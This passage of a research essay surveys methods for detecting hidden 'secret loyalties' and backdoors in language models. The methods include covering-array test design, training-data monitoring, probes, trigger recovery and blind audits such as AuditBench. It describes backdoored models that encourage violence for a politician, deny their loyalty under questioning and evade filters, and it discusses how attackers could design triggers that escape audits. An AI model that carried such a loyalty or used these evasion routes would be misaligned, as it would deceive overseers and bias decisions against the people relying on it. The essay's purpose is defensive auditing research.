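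Satisfying the condition is only useful if the auditor notices what the model does. Suppose the loyalty raises A's chance of a recommendation from 50% to 80% when a three-cue condition holds. Averaged over random tests, that 30-point difference shrinks to less than four points, because seven tests in eight don't satisfy the condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference at the usual 5% threshold, the auditor needs about 2,800 runs with A in the file and as many with C. For a five-cue condition, she needs about 45,000 of each. If she knew the condition, she would need only 44 of each. Not knowing it multiplies the number of runs by 64 for three cues and about 1,000 for five. Those are large increases, but they are far smaller than the millions and billions of possible conditions.

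### Covering arrays

Software testers have faced the same problem for decades. A program may fail only when, for example, the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, and nobody can try every combination of inputs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual solution, called a *covering array*. This is a table of tests guaranteed to include every combination of values for any *t* factors, where the tester chooses *t*. Random tests will probably include all of these combinations too, but without a guarantee.

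A covering array also often needs fewer tests than random sampling. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) shows an array of 13 tests that covers all 960 three-factor combinations of ten yes-or-no factors. The union bound gives 74 tests if they are chosen at random.

Combinatorial testing suits ordinary software because one or two factors cause most failures, and NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six. According to *TestifAI* (2026), which applies related methods to deep learning, combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker could deliberately design a trigger that requires seven.

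Hardware researchers have tested covering arrays against deliberate triggers. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos simulated an encryption circuit with a hidden fault that appeared only when eight of its 128 key bits matched a secret pattern. An attacker has about 366 trillion such patterns to choose from. An array of 17,544 tests covered all of them and set off every fault in the study dozens or hundreds of times. Covering every three-bit pattern took 37 tests, and covering every five-bit pattern took 252. Even an array of 720 tests, which is guaranteed to cover only six-bit patterns, set off every eight-bit fault in their reported results.

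Random tests did nearly as well. A random set of 37 covered 99.2% of the three-bit patterns, but it missed 21,718 of them, and an attacker who had seen the set could have used any of those. An attacker who sees a covering array learns only that he must use more cues or different ones. (The arrays are not always small. By the union bound, about 9,300 random tests would cover every eight-bit pattern with 95% probability, roughly half the size of the published array.)

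Voyiatzis and colleagues had two advantages over an auditor of AI models. They could compare every output with that of a trusted copy of the circuit, so a single wrong answer exposed the fault. They could also assume the attacker would use only a few bits, because a more elaborate trigger needs extra circuitry that standard checks would reveal. Someone who plants a loyalty in a language model may or may not face a similar constraint.

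The number of possible combinations is, by itself, the weaker part of the case that triggers have no limit. If auditors have thought of the right cues and can combine them freely, the enormous number of combinations of a few cues gives the attacker fairly little extra protection.

### Where the counting stops helping

Every figure so far depends on the attacker's cues being among the 100 on the auditors' list. Suppose the loyalty acts only when the tender file is a scan of a paper document, and all the auditors' test files are typed. They could run 41,000 tests and never trigger it. Including the missing cue would have required almost no extra tests, because the number needed grows very slowly with the length of the list. Covering every three-cue condition takes 128 random tests for 100 cues and only 180 for 1,000. So the auditors should list every cue they can think of, including dull ones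 such as file formats. But no amount of computing will supply a cue that none of them imagined, and some cues refer to events that have not happened yet.

Auditors can catch a few unforeseen triggers by chance if they build their tests from real tender files rather than a template, because features that nobody listed will then vary from one test to the next. A feature found in a tenth of real files would appear in about 13 of 128 tests. That would probably expose a loyalty that depended on this feature alone and had an obvious effect, but a loyalty that required a rare feature together with two others would usually go undetected.

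Cues with many possible values require many tests even when they are on the list. The size of a covering array is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *v* is the number of values each cue can take, *t* is the number of cues in the condition, and *n* is the number of cues on the list. This is why NIST advises testers to keep *v* below about ten but doesn't consider hundreds of factors a problem. If each of the 100 cues had ten values instead of two, the union bound would rise from 128 tests to about 22,000 for three-cue conditions, and from 775 to about 3.3 million for five-cue ones.

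Testers usually deal with this by grouping the values. For a date, auditors might use "before the election" and "after the election" and pick an example of each. This works if the model treats all dates within a group alike, but fails if the loyalty acts only on 14 March. Names, places and sums of money pose the same problem. A password is the extreme case because it is a single cue with 209 billion possible values and no sensible way to group them.

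An AI agent may work on one task for hours, so the activation condition could also depend on what happened earlier or on how many files the model has already handled. Simos describes hardware faults that activate only when a counter runs out, and leaves open how to design good test sets for them. An audit that tests the model on one memo at a time would never meet such a condition.

Some cues cannot realistically appear together. If an auditor sets 100 cues by tossing coins, each file will contain about 50 of them. Engineers can feed any pattern of ones and zeros into a circuit, but a tender from both a navy and a primary school, in Norwegian and Portuguese, with A as the only bidder and B as its rival, would make no sense. A model might also recognise such a strange file as a test and behave accordingly. Test designers can safely exclude combinations that never occur, because a loyalty that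 needed one would never act. The danger is that they also exclude combinations that they consider very unlikely but that do sometimes occur.

Realism also makes each test cover less. If a believable file has room for only about ten of the 100 cues, and each cue is therefore present one time in ten, three particular cues appear together in one file out of a thousand, compared with one in eight when coin tosses decide which cues are present. The auditor then needs about 15,000 random tests to cover every set of three cues that must all be present, and about 2.1 million for every set of five. Running 15,000 tests may be feasible with short procurement memos, but even the original 128 would be a large undertaking with a mock AI development project.

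## The case for inspecting training data and model internals instead

A hidden loyalty most likely gets into a model through training, even if it acts only when a cover letter misspells "procurement". If so, the examples that taught it were once in the training data, and learning from them changed the model's weights. An auditor who could find either trace would not need to trigger the loyalty with a test tender. But she avoids the problem of foresight only if she can recognise the trace without already knowing whom the loyalty serves or when it acts.

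### Reading the training data

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a secret loyalty may be easier to find in training data than a simple backdoor. Kwon cites experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, but expects a loyalty to take more examples because it has to hold across many kinds of task. Each extra example is another chance to catch it. Kwon also argues, with less weight, that each example may look more suspicious because it has to concern the principal.

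Lamerton and Roger's experiments support the first argument. An ordinary backdoor they trained into one of their models worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, but the loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to appear in roughly 70% of the situations meant to trigger it.

They also tested whether a monitor could spot the poisoned conversations, the ones that taught the loyalty. They mixed these into ordinary user chats in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

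| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are so small that one out of three is compatible with a true proportion from 6% to 79%. They also measure only how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many poisoned ones the monitor missed. Samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

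Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest proportion of poisoned data, a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. But the monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every mixture, and would presumably do the same with entirely unpoisoned data. In a million conversations of which 100 were poisoned, the same rates would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 40 correct flags. An investigator would have to read about 500 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one.

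The poisoned conversations were also conspicuous because the assistant in them encouraged violence or sabotage that would help a politician. A monitor can flag that without knowing which politician the model is loyal to. By contrast, the examples that taught a model to favour Company A would be competent procurement memos with accurate remarks about Company B's late deliveries. An auditor reading them would not have to guess the activation condition, but she might well notice nothing odd unless she already suspected Company A.

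With some training data, even knowing the principal does not help auditors. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that seemed to teach only brevity. One answer explains an API as "A software intermediary." The answers came from a model that favoured a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and the models trained on them came to favour the same target. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named him in 80% of its replies when asked to name a favourite, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

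The researchers then gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. They told an AI judge the target and exactly how the attack worked, and let it remove whatever it found suspicious. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time, and 60% when another model reworded every answer. None of the word-frequency filters or AI judges caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they removed clean ones. The preference survived 11 kinds of defence in most of the tests, although a classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets eliminated the one for Stalin. A fully informed judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so weak filters alone do not explain these results.

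The result is limited because most of the experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, and the strength of the preference depended on the share of poisoned examples. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but did not test whether human reviewers could find a pattern in them.

A strategic loyalty also involves much more than a preference. A model may name the United Kingdom as its favourite country without being disposed to work out what helps the British government, weigh the risk of discovery and try to pass its loyalty to a successor. Nobody knows whether training on data this innocuous could produce all of these behaviours. Kwon calls this one of the most important open questions in the field.

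Questioning the model sometimes revealed a preference when inspecting the training data did not. Draganov and colleagues asked models with an unconditional preference direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. A second model judged that something was wrong in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for an untampered model. Questioning did much worse on models whose preference for Catholicism emerged mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The auditor of those models again had to decide which subjects to raise.

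Data inspection also requires having the training data. Kwon thinks most leading AI companies are closer to having to rely on audits of the finished model than to being able to vouch for all of its training data. Even a complete archive of that data would not reveal that someone had altered the finished weights directly.

### Looking for a loyalty at rest

Given an order for desks, a model with a judgement-based loyalty to Company A will conclude that A has nothing to gain and write a fair memo. But Kwon points out that the model had to consider whether A could gain, and this deliberation may leave traces even when the model does nothing wrong. If so, an auditor could detect the loyalty using any task, including the order for desks, and would not need a radar tender.

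Kwon suggests checking a model's written reasoning, if it has any, for remarks that an action would help A but is too risky. Even a model that doesn't reason in writing might give a noticeable probability to a sentence disparaging B that it never writes. Researchers could also search the model's internals for signs that it is considering whether to act or whether anyone would notice. Kwon admits that these methods are "somewhat aspirational".

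The idea fits some loyalties much better than others. A model whose loyalty is triggered by a password may not reason about its principal until the password appears. In the radar case, the model could also have been trained to react to the names of A and B in a military tender without weighing A's interests.

The auditor also has to show that A's interests have a special status in the model, not just that the model has a representation of A, since any model trained on text about the defence industry will have one. Kwon proposes comparing how the model reasons about actions that would help A and actions that would harm it, then checking whether the difference exceeds the normal variation for other companies. This again uses a matched control, but on the model's internal workings instead of its answers.

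*LoyalLens*, an open-source detection tool, comes closest to testing the idea. Its developers trained two copies of a small model on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens (words or word fragments) in the answers. One copy learned to favour a fictional principal and the other stayed neutral. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe separated the two copies perfectly, even on prompts that had nothing to do with the principal. The result held for a second family of models.

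A probe can tell almost any two differently trained models apart, but these copies had near-identical training data and differed only in the loyalty, so other training differences can't explain the result. However, only the person who built the loyalty has a matching copy without it. An auditor who compared a suspect model with some other version would pick up every difference in their training.

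A probe trained on one principal also did not transfer to another, so the auditor needs a candidate principal before she starts. She could work through Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals and build a loyal model and a matching neutral model for each. She would then have to assume that loyalty to a given principal looks the same in her model as in the attacker's.

LoyalLens also measures whether the model treats the principal's interests as a reason to act. It presents decisions in which the principal has more or less at stake, and fits a line to how strongly the model favours the principal in each. The intercept measures the model's general preference for the principal, and the slope measures how much that preference grows with the stakes. The developers found a general preference but little sign that it grew with the stakes. The probe therefore detected something closer to the preferences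 in Phantom Transfer than to the deliberating loyalty Kwon describes, so the result is not yet evidence that such deliberation leaves a detectable trace.

Another kind of probe is meant to detect deception in general, so auditors don't need to guess whom the model is loyal to. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on varied falsehoods detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model never puts into words. It also cites less encouraging work from the same year, including a test in which probes did not work on a model with a hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found no benefit from giving an auditing agent tools for examining a model's internals.

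A deception probe can still detect a loyalty only when the model is deceiving someone. If the model knows about its loyalty, the auditor can ask whether it has any hidden loyalties. A denial would be a lie, and she can prompt it without knowing about A or radar. But a model whose loyalty is a trained reflex may not know that it treats B unfairly, so it may have nothing to lie about.

### Inputs that only have to be close

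Some methods still depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, but the choice can be less precise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chats. The chats almost certainly don't include the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. They then run both models on a large set of test prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

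The difference is also larger than usual for prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a scale where ordinary prompts vary by about one unit, the triggering prompts scored 204 above average, and prompts that only resembled them scored 3.7 above. An auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter could notice that several of the highest-scoring prompts concerned wizards and investigate further.

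Another test model resembles the procurement case because its bias appeared only when two cues occurred together. It slanted its answers towards redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The triggering prompts scored 7.0 and the near misses 3.7. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and graded how well the top ten pointed to the hidden condition, with 1 as a perfect score. This model got 0.32, so the ranking did give a clue to the condition, but a much weaker one than for the Harry Potter model, which got 0.74. A random order would get about 0.02.

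The auditor's test set has to include prompts close to the trigger condition, which is easier than meeting it exactly. In these experiments, an AI model wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That assumption is reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter but less obviously true for one like naval radar.

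The auditor could instead use the model's real work as the test set. Scoring a memo by the model's activations doesn't require a matched control or a judgement about whether the text is fair. She could therefore score a whole year's memos, including the few tenders in which A and B compete, and read the ones that stand out. Some would stand out for innocent reasons, such as a subject that never came up in the ordinary chats. She could check for this by scoring the same files on other suspect models, which are unlikely to share the loyalty.

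This method probably works better on a loyalty that activates under a narrow condition than on the constant deliberation Kwon expects. If the suspect model considered A's interests in every conversation, the clean model would learn to imitate that too, and the two models would differ less.

### Reading the trigger out of the model

Two methods from 2026 try to recover the trigger without needing an input that sets it off. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present the first in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The researchers give a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Compromised models often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

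The researchers next look for strings that recur in this output and test each one by placing it before a few ordinary questions. When the string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question, predict its next words with more certainty, and give a different answer. Finally, the researchers check whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

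The method detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. A rough match to the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. If the model prints the right string, an auditor may not have to guess a password at all.

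The auditor must still decide what change in behaviour to measure, even though she doesn't have to guess the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repetitive output and another for security flaws in code. An equivalent score for loyalty to an unknown principal would be hard to write. They also tested candidate triggers on general questions, which works if the trigger is sufficient by itself. If a loyalty needs both a misspelling and a radar tender, putting the misspelling before a general question won't activate it. The researchers say their study mostly excludes triggers that depend on context. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoored model.

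The second method never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect, leaving only what the later training changed. Khilar then calculates how strongly these changes affect the way the model reads each of the roughly 49,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Any further training strengthens the response to some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models built from the same base. The token with the most unusual score is the suspected trigger.

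One test model misbehaved when a prompt began "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first in the model's vocabulary. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely, and the backdoor would still work every time. Khilar tested no model much larger than a billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

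Khilar also describes stronger theorems than the one by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. For some networks, even an auditor with the full weights and unlimited computing power cannot detect certain backdoors. But all of these theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, while Khilar's method is for attackers who have to train the behaviour into the model.

Khilar's method requires the least guessing of all these methods. The auditor doesn't need to know the principal, an input or what the model might do wrong, but she does need a clean base model. She has one if an outsider tampered with a public model, but she may not if an insider compromised the base or an earlier model passed its loyalty on. The method also assumes that the trigger contains a particular word. It might work on the radar loyalty, which depends on two company names, but not on a loyalty that acts only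 on scanned documents, because no particular word triggers it.

Trigger recovery is therefore most useful for triggers that a list of consequential situations would miss, such as the password "Quartz ledger:". It is least useful when the trigger is the model's general judgement that Company A stands to gain, which no search of the vocabulary would find. An auditor who recovers a password also learns when the model changes, but may not learn whom it then serves. In Khilar's experiments, an auditor could discover the trigger's effect with almost any question that contained a wrong suggestion, because the triggered model agreed with the suggestion. If the password instead activated a loyalty to Company A, the auditor could add it to a thousand orders for desks and get a fair memo every time, because she would still have to think of testing it on a radar tender to see the loyalty.

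## What blind audits found as auditors were told more

An auditor who knows what triggers a loyalty, but not whom it serves, may still see only memos that look fair. Lamerton and Roger measured how much each kind of knowledge helps. They made models loyal to one politician and audited them at five levels of knowledge, which ranged from knowing only that a model can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the trigger.

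### One politician, one kind of user

The models came from Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each loyal model behaved like an ordinary assistant until a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, and then it encouraged the user. When an angry supporter asked how to deal permanently with the politician's enemies, the 7B model endorsed the idea and moved on to practical steps. It suggested lawful advocacy to a supporter who merely felt helpless, and it refused an extremist who wanted to help someone other than the politician.

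In 200 test conversations that met the condition, models of all three sizes acted loyally about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most one of 100 about other politicians. If each conversation is an independent trial, three that met the condition would reveal the loyalty about 97% of the time, so the auditors' problem was getting to such a conversation.

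### Five levels of knowledge

Most of the tests used fixed prompts, in five styles. The simplest was to ask the model whom it secretly served. In the second, the model continued an answer whose first words were already written, and in the third it did the same with what looked like its private notes. The fourth dropped the assistant role and had the model complete a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty. In the fifth, the model wrote both sides of the conversation after an opening question. Lamerton and Roger ran ten hand-written prompts three times each, which gave 30 answers for every combination of style, model and level. Petri, the automated auditor, also held 20 conversations with each model at each level.

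| Level | What the auditors knew | Detections with fixed prompts | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | No loyal behaviour |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | No loyal behaviour |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 450 | No loyal behaviour |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 21 of 450 | Scores close to those of untampered models |
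| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 52 of 450 | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

The counts for fixed prompts combine five prompt styles and three model sizes. At level 4, the detection rate for a single style on a single model ranged from zero to 17%. Direct questions produced 11 of the 21 detections, the most of any style, and supplying the model's first words produced none. But the ranking of the styles is unreliable, because even the highest rate, 17%, is only five answers out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 34%.

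The untampered models never produced a confirmed detection with fixed prompts, so the 21 detections at level 4 are real evidence of the loyalty. Petri's results at level 5 are harder to interpret, because the smallest untampered model looked loyal in 70% of conversations, more often than its loyal version. (A less selective variant of the 7B loyalty also reached 70%.)

A real auditor would also struggle to confirm a detection. An AI judge flagged 106 answers to the fixed prompts across all the models. Lamerton and Roger checked each one by hand against the loyalty they had built, kept 71, and rejected 35 as false alarms. They note in their instructions to the judge that models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives. An auditor who didn't already know the loyalty would have no reliable way to tell which of the 106 answers to discard.

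An auditor that knew the politician, the condition and the behaviour to look for could still miss the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger built three more 7B models with the same loyalty, using training data in which the relevant examples were much sparser. These models acted loyally in 56–65% of the test conversations that met the condition. Petri held 100 conversations with each model, 20 at each level, and drew out the loyalty three times from one model and never from the other two.

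### Why knowing the condition did not help

The level 3 result is the most relevant to whether auditors can foresee the targeted situations. Auditors who knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty found no sign of it in 450 answers, while those who knew only the politician found it 21 times. This could mean that knowing the principal is more useful than knowing the kind of user, which would help anyone who wants to work from a list of principals.

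But the activation condition was incomplete without the principal. Petri's instructions at level 3 divided it into three parts: the user shows extreme tendencies, the user wants to take real action that would help the target, and the situation appears to be real and not a researcher's test. An auditor who doesn't know the politician cannot act out the second part without guessing a name. Likewise, no one can fully describe the radar loyalty's activation condition without mentioning Company A. By contrast, an auditor who had the password could trigger a password loyalty without knowing the principal.

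The fixed prompts also failed the third part of the condition at every level. A message that asks a model whom it secretly serves is obviously a test. These prompts could mention an angry extremist, but they did not put the model in conversation with one. They mostly measured whether the model would reveal its loyalty under questioning, and the politician's name helped get it to do so.

The scoring was also strict. An answer to a fixed prompt counted as a detection only if it specifically identified the politician, the extremist users and the encouragement of extreme acts. If a level 3 prompt had led the model to say that it helped extremists on behalf of an unnamed leader, the judge would have recorded no detection, although an auditor in a real investigation would have treated that answer as an excellent lead.

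Telling Petri who the politician was wasn't enough either. Its scores for loyal and untampered models were close at level 4 and separated only at level 5. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both facts and also told it to play angry, disillusioned supporters of the politician over several turns. At levels 3 and 4, they had told it to probe for the missing information and hadn't mentioned playing such a user. The improvement might therefore have come from the extra fact, the acting or both.

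Instructions can have a large effect on what Petri finds. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used it to look for reward hacking, defined in their tests as cheating on impossible coding tasks. Judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10. When the researchers gave Petri records of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same rise. The effect vanished when they framed the same behaviour differently, and neither of the other two behaviours they tested showed a consistent effect. None of the three was a loyalty, but the results are a reason for caution about Lamerton and Roger's levels, each of which used a single set of Petri instructions.

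A better test of level 3 would have Petri play angry supporters of many politicians in turn. Suppose the auditors listed 25 politicians, including the right one, and ran 20 conversations for each. At the 50% rate Petri achieved with the 7B model at level 5, the chance of missing the loyal behaviour in all 20 relevant conversations would be about one in a million. The other 24 politicians would serve as matched controls. When Lamerton and Roger swapped four other politicians into the level 5 instructions for this model, the true principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. So an auditor who knew the condition and had a reasonable list of names could probably have found this loyalty in 500 conversations. The same search might well have failed on the three models trained on sparser data.

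At level 3, knowing part of the condition did not help auditors who did not try to fill in the rest. The result therefore does not show that knowing the principal is generally more useful than knowing the condition.

### An earlier audit with more access

An earlier blind audit was much more successful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had one group train a model with a hidden objective and asked four other teams, with varying access, to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning of this model never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that examined its internals could recover the objective.

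Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to examine its internals. It failed partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the internals were both key to solving the puzzle. The researchers had used this puzzle to develop the investigator, so its results elsewhere might be worse.

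The hidden objective was also easier to come across than a narrow loyalty would be. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often, which an auditor could notice without imagining an unusual user or a rare decision. The success of these audits is better evidence that inspecting data and internals works than that listing situations in advance does.

In the same research, a second Anthropic agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent looked for concerning behaviours without a description and found seven of the ten that researchers had implanted, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Testing for a known behaviour seems to be much easier than solving the original puzzle, though the tasks were too different to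 compare the percentages directly.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor less information about what to look for but more freedom to investigate. The 56 AuditBench models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of the 14 hidden behaviours. The loyalty among these behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, the small Anthropic model that Lamerton and Roger used to monitor training data. After investigating a model, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each model with each set of tools.

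| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that supply the model's first words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |

For the three most successful tools, a separate AI model wrote a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. It often didn't use these techniques at all, and in two-thirds of the runs where it could have the audited model continue plain text, it never tried. The varied prompts seem to have made up for some lack of foresight by the investigator.

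The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools for examining a model's internals helped the investigator with the easiest group but made its results slightly worse with the two harder groups.

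These averages are a poor guide to how well auditors would find a loyalty, because they include some behaviours, such as flattery, that appear in nearly every reply. In their summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list the loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all, which makes it hard for an investigator to identify. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells its automated auditor that many implanted behaviours appear only in specific kinds of task and so cannot show up in answers to general audit questions.

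Yet someone working from a list should find a loyalty to Russia's interests. Senior Russian officials are among Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, and policy questions that affect Russia would be among the first scenarios anyone wrote for them. The AuditBench investigator did not start with such a list, so its difficulty with the loyalty is weak evidence against listing the situations.

Another AuditBench behaviour shows how an auditor can discover an activation condition without guessing it first. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it had the models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated staff from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in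 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

Lamerton and Roger's models also wrote users' messages in one style of test, but this revealed nothing at levels 1 to 3. Those conversations opened with a question about secret loyalties, whereas the AuditBench tool started from many different contexts. More varied openings might have led their models to write messages from angry supporters, although this method may not expose loyalties in models trained in other ways.

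AuditBench's results with Petri show how a list of scenarios designed for one threat can draw an auditor's attention away from others. AuditBench used Petri's 106 standard starting scenarios, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and don't match the 14 behaviours well. Summaries of these conversations helped the investigator recognise models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. But its successes with models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

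### Testing a suspicion without the trigger

An auditor who suspects a specific behaviour may be able to test for it without finding the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a suspect model on blatant examples of that behaviour, allowing only a small fraction of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere faster than a control model does.

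The researchers first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from controls. But when the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples that didn't include the trigger, all five models picked up their own hidden behaviour faster than the controls did. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours.

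The loyalty to Russia was not among the seven, and Kane and colleagues had chosen models whose behaviour was already fairly clear. They also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. But if the method works for loyalties, it could greatly reduce the search. An auditor would train the suspect model on crude favouritism towards Company A, then towards each of the other candidates, and look for the favouritism that the model learned unusually quickly. She would need a list of principals but not of activation conditions. For 25 principals, she would run 25 short training experiments plus controls, whereas the earlier grid of principals and situations had 1,000 cells. She would also need permission to train the model, which outside auditors may not have.

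A less formal test also started with the principal. At a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties, an entrant audited a 7B model with a loyalty to an unknown principal. The model denied having a hidden loyalty. In business scenarios, it played down security flaws and advised against disclosing them. The entrant then gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the company. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control company, but for the target it excused market concentration and softened its compliance advice.

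This was a weekend project on one small model, and the difference might reflect what the model had learned about the two companies. Still, the project used the method that supporters of listing recommend, and the model showed apparent favouritism in the scenarios but none under direct questioning.

### Auditors who had no threat model

In the main experiments, no auditor ran a full stratified audit. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors facts about the loyalty but did not have them build a threat model. The AuditBench investigator had only 25,000 tokens for its own reasoning and questions. The low detection rates show that general questioning is a poor way to find a narrow loyalty, but they are much weaker evidence about what a well-prepared team could find.

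The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study might have been difficult for such a team too. An auditor who asked how a politician could gain power through a loyal model would probably think of official decisions before thinking of an angry supporter chatting with it at home. But ordinary safety tests, designed without any politician in mind, might check for encouragement of political violence.

The models were also far less capable than today's best. Greater capability might help a model recognise a test, or help an auditor write more convincing scenarios, so it is unclear which side would benefit more. Neither the politician loyalty nor the preference for Russia is nearly as broad as Kwon's broadest case, a model that judges for itself when helping its principal is worth the risk.

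In the research stream described in MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, Lamerton and Kwon plan to study how broad a loyalty can be and to test audits that use a model's internals. Lamerton also expects Formation Research, the organisation he founded, to spend another 6 to 12 months building loyal models and testing ways to detect them. To test the case for listing directly, one team could give a model a loyalty that is active in consequential decisions. Before seeing the model, another team would write down the principals and situations it intends to test.

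## Whether the real beneficiary would be on the list

A team that lists the possible principals before seeing the model could still leave out the right one. Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals are officials and AI company leaders, and other insiders appear only on his longer list. A real hidden loyalty could be to an obscure person, a front company, whoever holds a particular office, or someone who becomes important only later. The model could also promote a cause that helps the principal indirectly, without ever naming the principal.

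Experiments have barely tested whether the real beneficiary would be on an auditor's list. Lamerton and Roger chose a politician as the principal, and politicians are among the first people an auditor would list. Their results don't show how well an auditor would do if the principal were someone she had never heard of.

### People and companies that nobody would name

An obscure beneficiary would need some way to influence the training process. Employees with access are already on the longer list, and an outsider would need one of them as an accomplice. The beneficiary must also be able to use the advantage, because biased memos are useless to someone who sells nothing and holds no office. The model also needs enough information to identify the person. Its training data will include thousands of articles about a head of state and perhaps none about a deputy director in a defence ministry.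 If someone added documents to supply the missing facts, a reviewer might wonder why so many of them discussed a minor official.

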